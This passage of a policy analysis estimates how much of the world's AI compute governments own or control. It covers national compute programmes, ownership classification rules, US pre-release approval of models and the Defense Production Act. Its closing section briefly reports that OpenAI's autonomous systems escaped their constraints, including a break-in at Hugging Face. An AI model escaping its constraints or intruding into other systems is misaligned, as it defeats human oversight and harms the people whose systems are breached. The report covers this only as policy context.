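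The French state also lends to Mistral and buys from it. Bpifrance was one of seven banks that lent Mistral $830 million in March 2026 for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300s. Those chips provide about 34,000 H100e of computing power, nearly as much as all of EuroHPC's operating machines combined. The armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use Mistral's models and software on infrastructure that France controls, and the public employment agency uses its models for staff tools. These contracts give the state access to the models but not ownership of them.

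Mistral also had help from European public computing early on, and it thanked the operators of Leonardo when it released its first model in 2023. It has since turned to its own and rented chips, so Leonardo may have mattered most when the company had few alternatives.

### Owning machines or buying access

A government that owns a supercomputer decides who uses it and for what. Germany and EuroHPC could give one team all of JUPITER for two months, and no supplier could raise the price or give the time to a preferred customer. But chips become outdated quickly, and the owner has to keep using them. Leonardo opened in 2022, and each of its chips already counts as only a third of an H100. Public owners also have to give physicists and climate scientists a fair share of the machine's time.

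Buying access avoids some of these problems. India had tens of thousands of chips available within about two years of approving its programme, because companies already had them or could order them. If the chips become obsolete, the companies bear most of the loss. But the government keeps nothing when the contract ends. In a shortage, its users would depend on the contract terms, and a cloud company might make more money by serving someone else.

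The gigafactory rules show how little influence a state can have when it pays for a minority of the computing. Open Future found that the tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers, keep control over the capacity they rent and offer services outside the site's sovereignty conditions. A European gigafactory could therefore spend much of its first few years running American companies' services, even though the plan is meant to reduce dependence on those companies. The EU may accept this because the alternative is paying for far more of the capacity itself.

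South Korea's arrangement falls between owning computing power and buying access to it, and may be the best design for a government that wants domestic models soon. The state pays for the chips and can assign them to teams, while cloud companies supply the buildings and staff. The arrangement works only in a country that already has capable cloud companies.

### Could a pooled effort reach the frontier?

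Supporters of a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly, think public programmes fail because they divide their resources. This view has some merit, since JUPITER alone, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, could reach the mid-2026 compute threshold for a frontier model in about two months. A team as good as the one behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 might need less compute than that.

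Combined, the chips of all five programmes would need a little over four months to match the computation used to train Grok 4. This is only a theoretical figure, because the chips are spread over dozens of sites on two continents and companies own a third of them.

Money is a bigger obstacle to leading the field. The commitments in the table total about $17 billion over several years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects in about a week. At the price xAI paid for Colossus, $17 billion would buy about 490,000 H100e, fewer than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, and leave nothing for researchers or electricity. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but most of the money is already set aside for other purposes.

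The gigafactories' late start makes it harder for them to match the largest training runs. They are due to start work within 18 months of selection in early 2027, so probably in the second half of 2028. A large one with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in two months. But if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year until mid-2028, the same site would need about two years to reach a tenth of the computation in the largest run. Growth may well slow before then, which would help public projects that start late.

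A pooled programme could plausibly produce a model within a year of the leaders if it gave one strong team a whole large machine and let it ignore national quotas. The five governments have shown little interest in that. Each has to serve its own languages, companies and voters, and a joint laboratory in Bristol or Jülich would be hard to justify in Seoul or New Delhi. Pooling would be expensive even within Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a CERN for AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The EU's step in this direction, a research network called RAISE, began that November with a pilot budget of €107 million.

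## How the answer changes with the rule for classifying owners

South Korea's government owns AI chips that sit in companies' data centres, while India's pays part of the bill for chips that companies own. Anyone adding up state computing power has to decide whether to include either of them. At least five rules are defensible:

- Legal title: the holder is whoever owns the hardware.
- Source of funds: the holder is whoever paid for it. Pilz and colleagues class a private project as hybrid if a government supplied more than 25% of the money.
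- Controlling shareholder: the holder is whoever controls the company that owns the hardware.
- Day-to-day use: the holder is whoever runs most of the work on it.
- Legal power to command: the holder is any state that can lawfully order the owner to hand over the hardware or run a particular job.

Epoch AI's database of large clusters lists owners and users in separate fields. It defines the owner as whoever owns the hardware, who may be neither the building's owner nor the long-term renter. Under an early plan for the Abilene site, Oracle would lease a cluster to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The database lists Oracle as the owner, with Microsoft and OpenAI among the users. The choice of rule matters when one of the parties is a state, but all three here are companies, so it doesn't affect the public-private split.

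### Eight holders under the five rules

In this table, "company" means that no state counts as the holder. Several cells are judgements, because the contracts are not public.

| Holder | Legal title | Source of funds | Controlling shareholder | Day-to-day use | Legal power to command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Unclear | Hybrid | State | Hybrid | State |
| Planned Argonne centre | Probably company | Probably company | Probably company | Probably hybrid | State |
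| Stargate UAE | Probably company | Hybrid | Unclear | Company | State |
| China Mobile | Company | Company | State | Hybrid | State |
| DeepSeek | Company | Company | Company | Company | State |
| Mistral | Company | Company | Company | Company | State |
| Hyperscaler's government cloud | Company | Company | Company | State | State |
| Contractor-operated national laboratory | State | State | State | State | State |

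China Mobile owns its chips and buys them mainly with money from its customers, so it counts as a company under the rules based on chip ownership and funding. Under the shareholder rule, it counts as government because the central government owns most of it. Some people would reasonably object that a state-owned company's profits are the state's money, but accepting this would make the funding rule depend on who owns the company, as the shareholder rule already does.

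The government cloud changes class only if the rule counts who uses it. Amazon pays for and owns its Top Secret region, but the intelligence agencies run their work there. A broad funding rule could make the region hybrid, though, because the agencies' fees eventually repay Amazon. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly defines "public compute" broadly, as schemes that use government funds to give particular groups access to computing, including vouchers for private clouds. By that definition, the 38,000 chips on India's government portal are public compute whenever subsidised users rent them.

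At a national laboratory, a contractor's employees run machines that the government owns. Lawrence Livermore's contractor is a company whose partners include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel. If the shareholder rule applied to operators instead of owners, the laboratory would no longer count as a state holder. That would be strange, because the laboratory looks after nuclear warheads on government orders.

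Lux has no shareholders, so its cell shows who controls the machine day to day, which is the Department of Energy. AMD paid part of the cost and gets half the computing time, so Lux is hybrid whether classified by funding or by use. The planned Argonne centre could be more private than Lux. Argonne wants at least $6 billion of private finance for the first phase, so the government's share would pass 25% only if it put in more than $2 billion, a quarter of the Office of Science's annual budget.

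Epoch AI labels Stargate UAE "Public/Private", which fits its mix of state-backed and American partners. Classifying it by shareholder is harder, because Sheikh Tahnoun may control G42 as a private individual. OpenAI is the main user however the owners are classified.

Mistral is a company under the first four rules because the French state has only a minority stake. If the seven banks lending for Mistral's data centre contributed equally, Bpifrance's share would be 14%, which is below 25%. But Epoch AI also lists a planned gigawatt campus in France as "Public/Private", with Mistral as the user and French and Emirati investors. If the campus opens as planned, Mistral could be classed as a private company while doing much of its work on a hybrid machine.

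The use rule is also ambiguous for chatbots, because the user could be either the company running the chips or the customer asking the question. Epoch AI counts OpenAI as the user of the chips that answer a civil servant's question, and estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If public bodies sent a tenth of all requests, they would account for about 5% of OpenAI's compute, or 87,000 H100e. Counting that compute as government use would add a lot to the government total but hardly change OpenAI's position.

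### Official tests of state control

Statisticians have dealt with mixed ownership for decades, mostly because governments like to keep debts off their books. The 2008 System of National Accounts, the international manual for measuring economies, defines control of a company as the ability to determine its general policy. It lists eight signs of government control:

- a majority of the votes
- control of the board
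- control over the appointment of senior staff
- control of key committees
- a golden share
- tight regulation
- being the dominant customer
- conditions attached to government loans

One sign can be enough, or several weaker ones can add up.

The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises similarly count a company as state-owned if the state holds most of the voting shares or has an equivalent degree of control by other means. Small holdings through independent asset managers don't count. This exception matters for AI because Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns one or two percent of most large listed companies, including Microsoft and Alphabet, which aren't Norwegian state enterprises in any ordinary sense.

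By these tests, China Mobile is clearly state-controlled and DeepSeek isn't, at least based on public information about its shareholders. ByteDance is harder to classify. Its golden share gives the state only one of three directors, so the answer depends on what the other two can decide without the state's consent. G42 is also hard to classify because neither test clearly covers a security official who controls a company in his own name.

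The national accounts also separate government from the companies it controls. In the European version, a state-controlled body counts as part of government if its sales cover less than half of its production costs over several years. Otherwise it is a public corporation. A national supercomputing centre that gives away computing time is therefore part of government, while China Mobile, which makes a profit, is a public corporation. Estimates of how much the state holds depend on whether they count only government bodies or the whole public sector.

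Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, classifies public-private partnerships by who bears most of the risk, such as the risk of building late or failing to deliver the service. It also puts the asset on the government's books if the government finances most of the capital cost. That threshold is much higher than 25%, and the difference could decide how researchers classify the EU's jointly financed gigafactories. In an early plan described by interface, a European think tank, an EU fund would cover about a third of each site's capital cost, which is more than 25% but less than half. Under the later tender rules, the EU's maximum of 17% plus matching national money would also cover about a third.

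The gigafactories would count as hybrid at a 25% threshold and as private at 50%. The seven would together have about 1.5 million H100e, so the choice of threshold could reclassify more computing power than governments outside China now own. The public money also buys computing time in advance, which some accountants would call a purchase rather than funding.

The funding rule would reclassify many American data centres as hybrids if all tax relief counted as government money. An American company that buys servers can get relief worth up to 21% of their cost in the first year, and Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25% state sales tax, which brings the total to about 27%. This relief shouldn't count in full, because every profitable business can deduct its costs.

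### Recounting the world's compute

A strict count includes only machines that public bodies own. At the end of 2025, the US Department of Energy's El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier had about 91,000 H100e between them. EuroHPC's machines add 37,000, South Korea's government purchase 26,000, Switzerland's Alps 11,000, and the British and Japanese public machines 6,000 each:

91,000 + 37,000 + 26,000 + 11,000 + 6,000 + 6,000 = 177,000 H100e

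That is 0.9% of the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by then. The 0.9% includes university machines and some Korean chips that may have arrived later, but it leaves out smaller machines and any secret ones. A secret American cluster of 100,000 H100e would add half a percentage point.

The list that Pilz and colleagues made in March 2025 allows a rough check. They found 850,000 H100e in the United States, about 75% of the total, so the whole list had around 1.1 million. Governments and universities owned 15% of that, which would be about 170,000. The close match is partly luck, because the list includes Chinese machines and predates JUPITER. The check will also be hard to repeat, since Epoch AI has deprecated the dataset in favour of one that covers whole data centres.

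Chinese local governments may have bought another 160,000 H100e, which brings the count to 337,000, or 1.7%. China's three state telecom operators reported 231,000 in March 2026. Adding those gives 568,000, or 2.8%, which is probably the best available estimate under the controlling-shareholder rule. That estimate could easily be off by half, mainly because the Chinese figures are uncertain.

Some people would count every Chinese company as an arm of the state. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts their holdings at about 1.16 million H100e, which is 5.8% of 20 million. This figure already includes the local centres and the telecom operators, so it has to replace them:

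177,000 + 1,160,000 ≈ 1.34 million H100e, or 6.7%

China's official total for that date was 1.6 million, which would raise the share to about 9%. ChinaTalk's estimate is even higher, but it includes rented computing, so it doesn't measure ownership.

Epoch AI puts the last group, sovereign AI, at around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Converting that into a share of the world's stock takes three steps. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the fourth quarter, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If its share was the same all year and sovereign buyers paid ordinary prices, the result is:

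13.3 million × 0.655 × 0.15 ≈ 1.3 million H100e

The estimate of 1.3 million H100e may be a little high, judging by Nvidia's sales in dollars. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand* reports that sovereign revenue exceeded $30 billion in Nvidia's financial year to January 2026. At the $35,000 per chip that xAI paid for Colossus, $30 billion would buy about 860,000 H100e. Newer chips cost less for the same speed, so 1.3 million is still possible.

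Simply adding the 1.3 million would count some machines twice, because JUPITER and the British, Korean and Japanese machines use Nvidia chips that Nvidia may have recorded as sovereign AI. The term excludes American projects, so the American machines can't overlap. The safest course is to keep those 91,000 H100e and drop the other 86,000 from the strict count:

91,000 + 1,160,000 + 1,300,000 ≈ 2.6 million H100e, or 13%

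| What counts as the state's | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Public machines outside China | 177,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, plus Chinese local centres | 337,000 | 1.7% |
| The same, plus China's state telecom operators | 568,000 | 2.8% |
| Public machines outside China and all Chinese-owned chips | 1.34 million | 6.7% |
| US government machines, all Chinese-owned chips and 2025 sovereign AI | 2.6 million | 13% |
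| The same, plus earlier sovereign AI and smuggled chips | 3.5 million | 18% |

The low estimate for the state is therefore just under 2% and the high one 13%. The 18% in the last row uses an even broader definition. Futurum Group says sovereign revenue more than tripled in the year, so the previous year's was at most about $10 billion, or roughly 290,000 H100e at Colossus's price. The remaining 660,000 is Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Some of these may also be counted twice, because Nvidia named Singapore among its five main sovereign markets, and investigators suspect that a Singaporean company passed chips on to China.

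Even 13% overstates the government share, because companies own most sovereign AI hardware. Britain, for example, is also on Nvidia's list, but its main public AI machine cost about £225 million, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's sovereign revenue for the year, so most of the British sales must have gone to other buyers. A government may have helped company-owned projects with land, a power connection or a promise to buy computing time, but that help doesn't normally let a minister decide how the chips are used.

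Private companies hold the majority under any ownership rule. Epoch AI puts the five American hyperscalers' share at 71%, and no state controls any of them. Even if states owned every other AI chip in the world, including those of CoreWeave and xAI, they would hold only 29%.

Sales in 2026 don't change this, although sales to customers other than hyperscalers are growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers, up 71% from a year earlier, and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, up 195%. Sovereign projects presumably fall mostly in this second group, which made up 44% of the total. If all of this group's sales were sovereign and Nvidia still supplied 65.5% of the world's new compute,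 sovereign projects would account for about 29% of new compute. Huawei would add little, because Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Counting computing by who uses it is harder, because nobody publishes a worldwide figure for how much governments rent. Amazon's plan to build 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers shows how much this rule could change the count. At Abilene's ratio of H100e to power, those facilities would hold about 1.1 million H100e, six times the strict count, and Amazon would own all of it. That is still only 5.6% of the 2025 stock, and the stock will be much larger by the time Amazon finishes building.

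### Authority and capability

The command rule reverses the result because every data centre is in some country. Around 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, where the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. About 10% ended up in China, whose government has broader powers and faces fewer challenges in court. If having such powers over chips counts as holding them, states hold nearly all of them.

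Some chips have two state holders under this rule. The UAE has police and soldiers near Stargate UAE, while the United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The two governments could give conflicting orders about the same machine. National shares can therefore add up to more than 100%, which is a flaw in a measure of who holds what.

Supporters of the command rule have a good argument about emergencies. A company's title to its chips depends on the law, and governments have suspended property rights in wartime. In 1917, for example, the US navy took over private radio stations. A count based on title a month earlier would have badly understated how many stations the navy could soon use.

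Critics reply that the rule measures authority, not capability. A power to command is usually limited to certain purposes, and a court may narrow it further. An order to take over a cluster also doesn't supply people who know how to use it. If the US government took over Colossus 1, it would have 300,000 H100e. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the cluster could reach the mid-2026 compute threshold for a frontier model in about five days. But assembling the data, the software and a team that had done such a run before would probably take months, unless the company's own staff agreed to help.

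Official practice mostly supports the critics. The OECD's guidelines don't normally treat genuine regulation as control, and under national accounting rules a heavily regulated company can still count as setting its own general policy. If regulation counted as control, statisticians would have to class nearly every bank, airline and power company as part of the state.

The distinction is harder to draw in China, where officials can influence a company without a formal order. DeepSeek's reported attempt to train on Huawei chips is an example, though there is only weak evidence that the state chooses the company's research. Counting all Chinese chips as the state's, which assumes the most state control possible, adds only about four percentage points to the 2.8% estimate.

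Classifying owners by which government can legally command them is more useful for comparing one state with another. Based on where the chips are, the US government could give orders to the owners of about seven times as much computing power as the Chinese government could. Owners in China might obey orders faster, which would offset some of the US lead in a short crisis.

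## What would show capability moving from companies to states

Governments could gain ground on companies in two ways. They could acquire their own chips, models or researchers, or they could leave these with companies and decide what companies do with them. By December 2026, the first had hardly happened, but the US government had gained a noticeable say over which models companies release.

### Signs of a shift in holdings

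| Sign | Threshold | Where to look | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government training run | A tenth of the compute of the largest known company run | Epoch AI's model data, technical reports | Not met: about a thirtieth at best |
| Government chip purchases | 5% of the computing power sold in a year | Epoch AI's ownership data, public tenders | Not met: public machines outside China were 0.9% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 |
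| Movement of senior researchers | A net gain of 31 authors of frontier-model papers in a year | Author lists checked against career records | No published count; governments hired 2% of new North American AI PhDs in 2024 |

The training threshold is currently 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The closest public candidate, China's Intern-S1-Pro, may have used about 1.5 × 10²⁵. A run three or four times as large would meet the current threshold, but the true threshold could be several times higher if a company has done a larger run without disclosing it. So a government run should count as evidence of a shift only if outside testers also place the model within a year of the leading models.

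Vendors sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they reached about 33 million, and a 5% threshold would be 1.7 million. The Department of Energy's Lux added 10,000, and even the planned centre at Argonne would be less than 1% of a year's sales. A much lower threshold would be hard to use because Epoch AI's data don't list governments separately.

DeepSeek's core group has 31 researchers, a rough minimum for an experienced team. Recent government hiring falls far short of recruiting such a team. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the federal personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, not people who train models.

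Governments are getting more access to company models, but this doesn't move capability to states, because companies still own the models. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Signs of a shift in control

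| Sign | Threshold | Where to look | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity or board rights | A board seat, a veto or 10% of the votes in a frontier developer | Deal trackers, company filings | No known US case; one of three directors at a ByteDance subsidiary in China |
| Compulsory orders | A binding order to supply or change a model, or hand over computing time | Court records, company statements | Threatened in the US in February 2026, not carried out |
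| Licences | A rule against training or releasing a model without a permit | Laws and regulations | US licence for foreign access to two models, for 18 days; China registers public AI services |
| Approval before release | Two leading developers in a year hold back a model until officials agree | Company announcements | Nearly met in the US in June and July 2026 |

### Shares without much control

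The US government now often takes stakes in companies. The Council on Foreign Relations recorded $26.7 billion of announced investments in 30 deals between January 2025 and July 2026, including a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August, the Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* counted 31 deals. They covered steel, critical minerals, semiconductors, nuclear power, rocket motors and quantum computing, but not the development of AI models.

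Taking shares in a company can even leave a government with fewer powers than it had before. Fortune (2026) reports that the government dropped terms of Intel's earlier $2.2 billion CHIPS Act grant that had let it reclaim money and share in profits. It also points out that the government's stakes in unlisted companies have no public securities filings, so a stake in an unlisted AI developer could be hard to trace.

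The government can't easily buy a large stake in the leading developers. Reason (2026) describes a Republican bill that would let agencies buy up to 15% of a company through the Defense Production Act Fund, which could grow to $2 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so the entire fund would buy about 0.2% of it. The company would also have to be unable to raise private equity on reasonable terms, and Anthropic doesn't appear to meet that condition. A government that wanted 10% of Anthropic would need about $97 billion or something else to offer in exchange, as it had with Intel, which handed over shares for subsidies the government had already promised.

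### The Defense Production Act

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives defence orders priority, to obtain Claude on the military's terms. The government instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which doesn't compel the company to supply anything.

Whether the threat was lawful depends on the exact demand. In the Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes an order to supply the existing Claude without contractual limits from an order to retrain it. He considers the law on the first demand contested and the second demand more extreme. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, says in WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that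 no government has used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump repealed the order in 2025, but the precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the law doesn't cover AI at all.

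An order to retrain a model might also fail in practice. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that removing safety training produces a fundamentally different and less predictable system. That seems overstated for modest changes, since ClaudeGov already has fewer restrictions than the public version. But Anthropic's staff made ClaudeGov willingly, and engineers forced to retrain a model might not do equally good work.

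At the time of the threat, the law was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. In October, *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) still described it as a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention. Congress has a long history of extending the law, so a permanent lapse is unlikely, but a developer could challenge an order that relied on an expired provision.

### Approval before release

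Under the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA director decides which models count as powerful, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order says that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises compulsory licensing. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the final text as a timid compromise.

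Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it restricted the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch about twelve days later.

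Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no law authorizes. The sequence of events supports this. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best models, so its agreement was not entirely voluntary. But Fable 5 was already on the market when the government acted, so GPT-5.6 is the only leading model whose release was clearly delayed until the government consented, and the delay was short.

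Secrecy makes later cases harder to identify. The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary scheme in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that they were still unpublished and that it was unclear which models the scheme covered. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a company that delays a model is fixing a problem of its own or waiting for the federal government.

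### The Accord, the Force and the European Commission

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

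The accord therefore moves very little control to the state. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors report to the company's board, not to an agency. The accord could matter more later, because the text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Real control would shift to the state if a law kept the four layers but sent the auditors' reports to a regulator with power to stop a release.

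Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a coordinating body, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not work as a research laboratory. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter requires it to review how the government learns of AI incidents and how agencies could respond under their existing powers. The Force has 120 days to report, until around the beginning of February 2027. A recommendation for new powers would be more significant than the Force's creation.

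The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud. Its work is ordinary law enforcement and gives officials no authority over what developers build.

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need a permit to train or release a model, so these powers don't meet the threshold for licences. The Commission does not appear to have recalled a frontier model yet. If it did, the developer could withdraw from the EU and keep selling elsewhere, whereas a company based in the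 United States can't easily escape an American order.

### Should the state build, direct or regulate?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most mental work) before China does. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had predicted such a project, partly because he thought start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies. A state project would also let elected officials make the decisions about a dangerous technology.

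The American government could afford to build frontier-scale computing capacity. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, a share that would now come to about $125 billion a year. At the price xAI paid for Colossus, that would buy about 3.5 million H100 equivalents, twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But $125 billion is about a sixth of what the four biggest corporate spenders planned to spend in 2026.

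Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, a rival state would probably speed up its own work or sabotage the project, whose data centres would be too large to hide. A more practical objection is that a state AI project would have to recruit from existing companies or absorb them, and could lose a year or more of the lead it was meant to protect. The atomic bomb project did not have this problem in 1942, because no company was already building atomic bombs.

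In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke thought outright nationalisation unlikely and expected the US government to gain control gradually, one policy tool at a time. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. Supporters of gradual control can say that it keeps successful teams together and that officials can stop once they have dealt with a particular danger. They also have a good argument about accountability, since voters can't remove the chief executive of an AI company who decides what the armed forces may do with a model.

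The best reply is that informal control can escape accountability too. If officials act through private requests, a court may have no order to review. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or approve the release of one company's model while holding back a competitor's, though it acknowledges that the June controls on Anthropic may have been justified. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, objects on economic grounds that government stakes in companies weaken the market competition behind American innovation. There is little evidence yet for or against this in AI, because the government's known stakes are in other industries.

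Under the remaining proposal, companies would keep building the models and Congress would set the rules. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Companies would still risk their own money, and developers would know in advance what officials could demand. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order has already created one necessary part, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

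A regulator would still depend on companies for much of its information and expertise. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review can miss dangers if the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short, and thirty days is not long to examine a system that took months to build. Regulation also works mainly by blocking things, such as a model that helps criminals hack hospitals. A regulator can't make a company build the defensive tool that hospitals need.

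Regulation seems the easiest of the three to correct, because Congress can amend a law or a court can strike down part of it. It is a poor choice for anyone convinced that a single company's breakthrough could decide a war. They would want the state to hold the model itself, and would probably accept a slow start.

### What could widen or narrow the gap

Revenue is the main reason the companies' lead is growing. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year, about 19 times the federal government's estimated spending on core AI research in 2025. Companies can also use their newest models in their own research before anyone else gets them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to list on the stock market, which would bring in more private money. Listing could also make them more cautious towards the government, since an order like the one in June would alarm new shareholders. The companies'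 capability and the government's control over them could therefore grow at the same time.

A market fall would slow company spending and might lead to public rescues. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury owned about 61% of it, but had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. A developer that could no longer raise private money would also meet the main condition of the Republican equity bill. But a fall would hurt public projects that depend on private finance, including the Argonne centre and the EU's gigafactories. States would gain on companies only if they kept buying while companies cut back.

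In a war, governments would probably issue compulsory orders to companies before they built public laboratories. A government can take over existing equipment within weeks, as the US navy did with radio in 1917, but a new AI data centre takes a year or more to build. A long war could also change who holds the capability, if the government paid for computing clusters and kept them afterwards.

A serious AI incident could also move control to governments quickly, though the response to the incidents of 2026 suggests it would have to be worse than they were. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes how OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints several times, beginning with a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. Congress may take a harder line from January 2027.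 Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the technology companies. An incident that killed people or shut down a power grid would put far more pressure on the White House and Congress to act.
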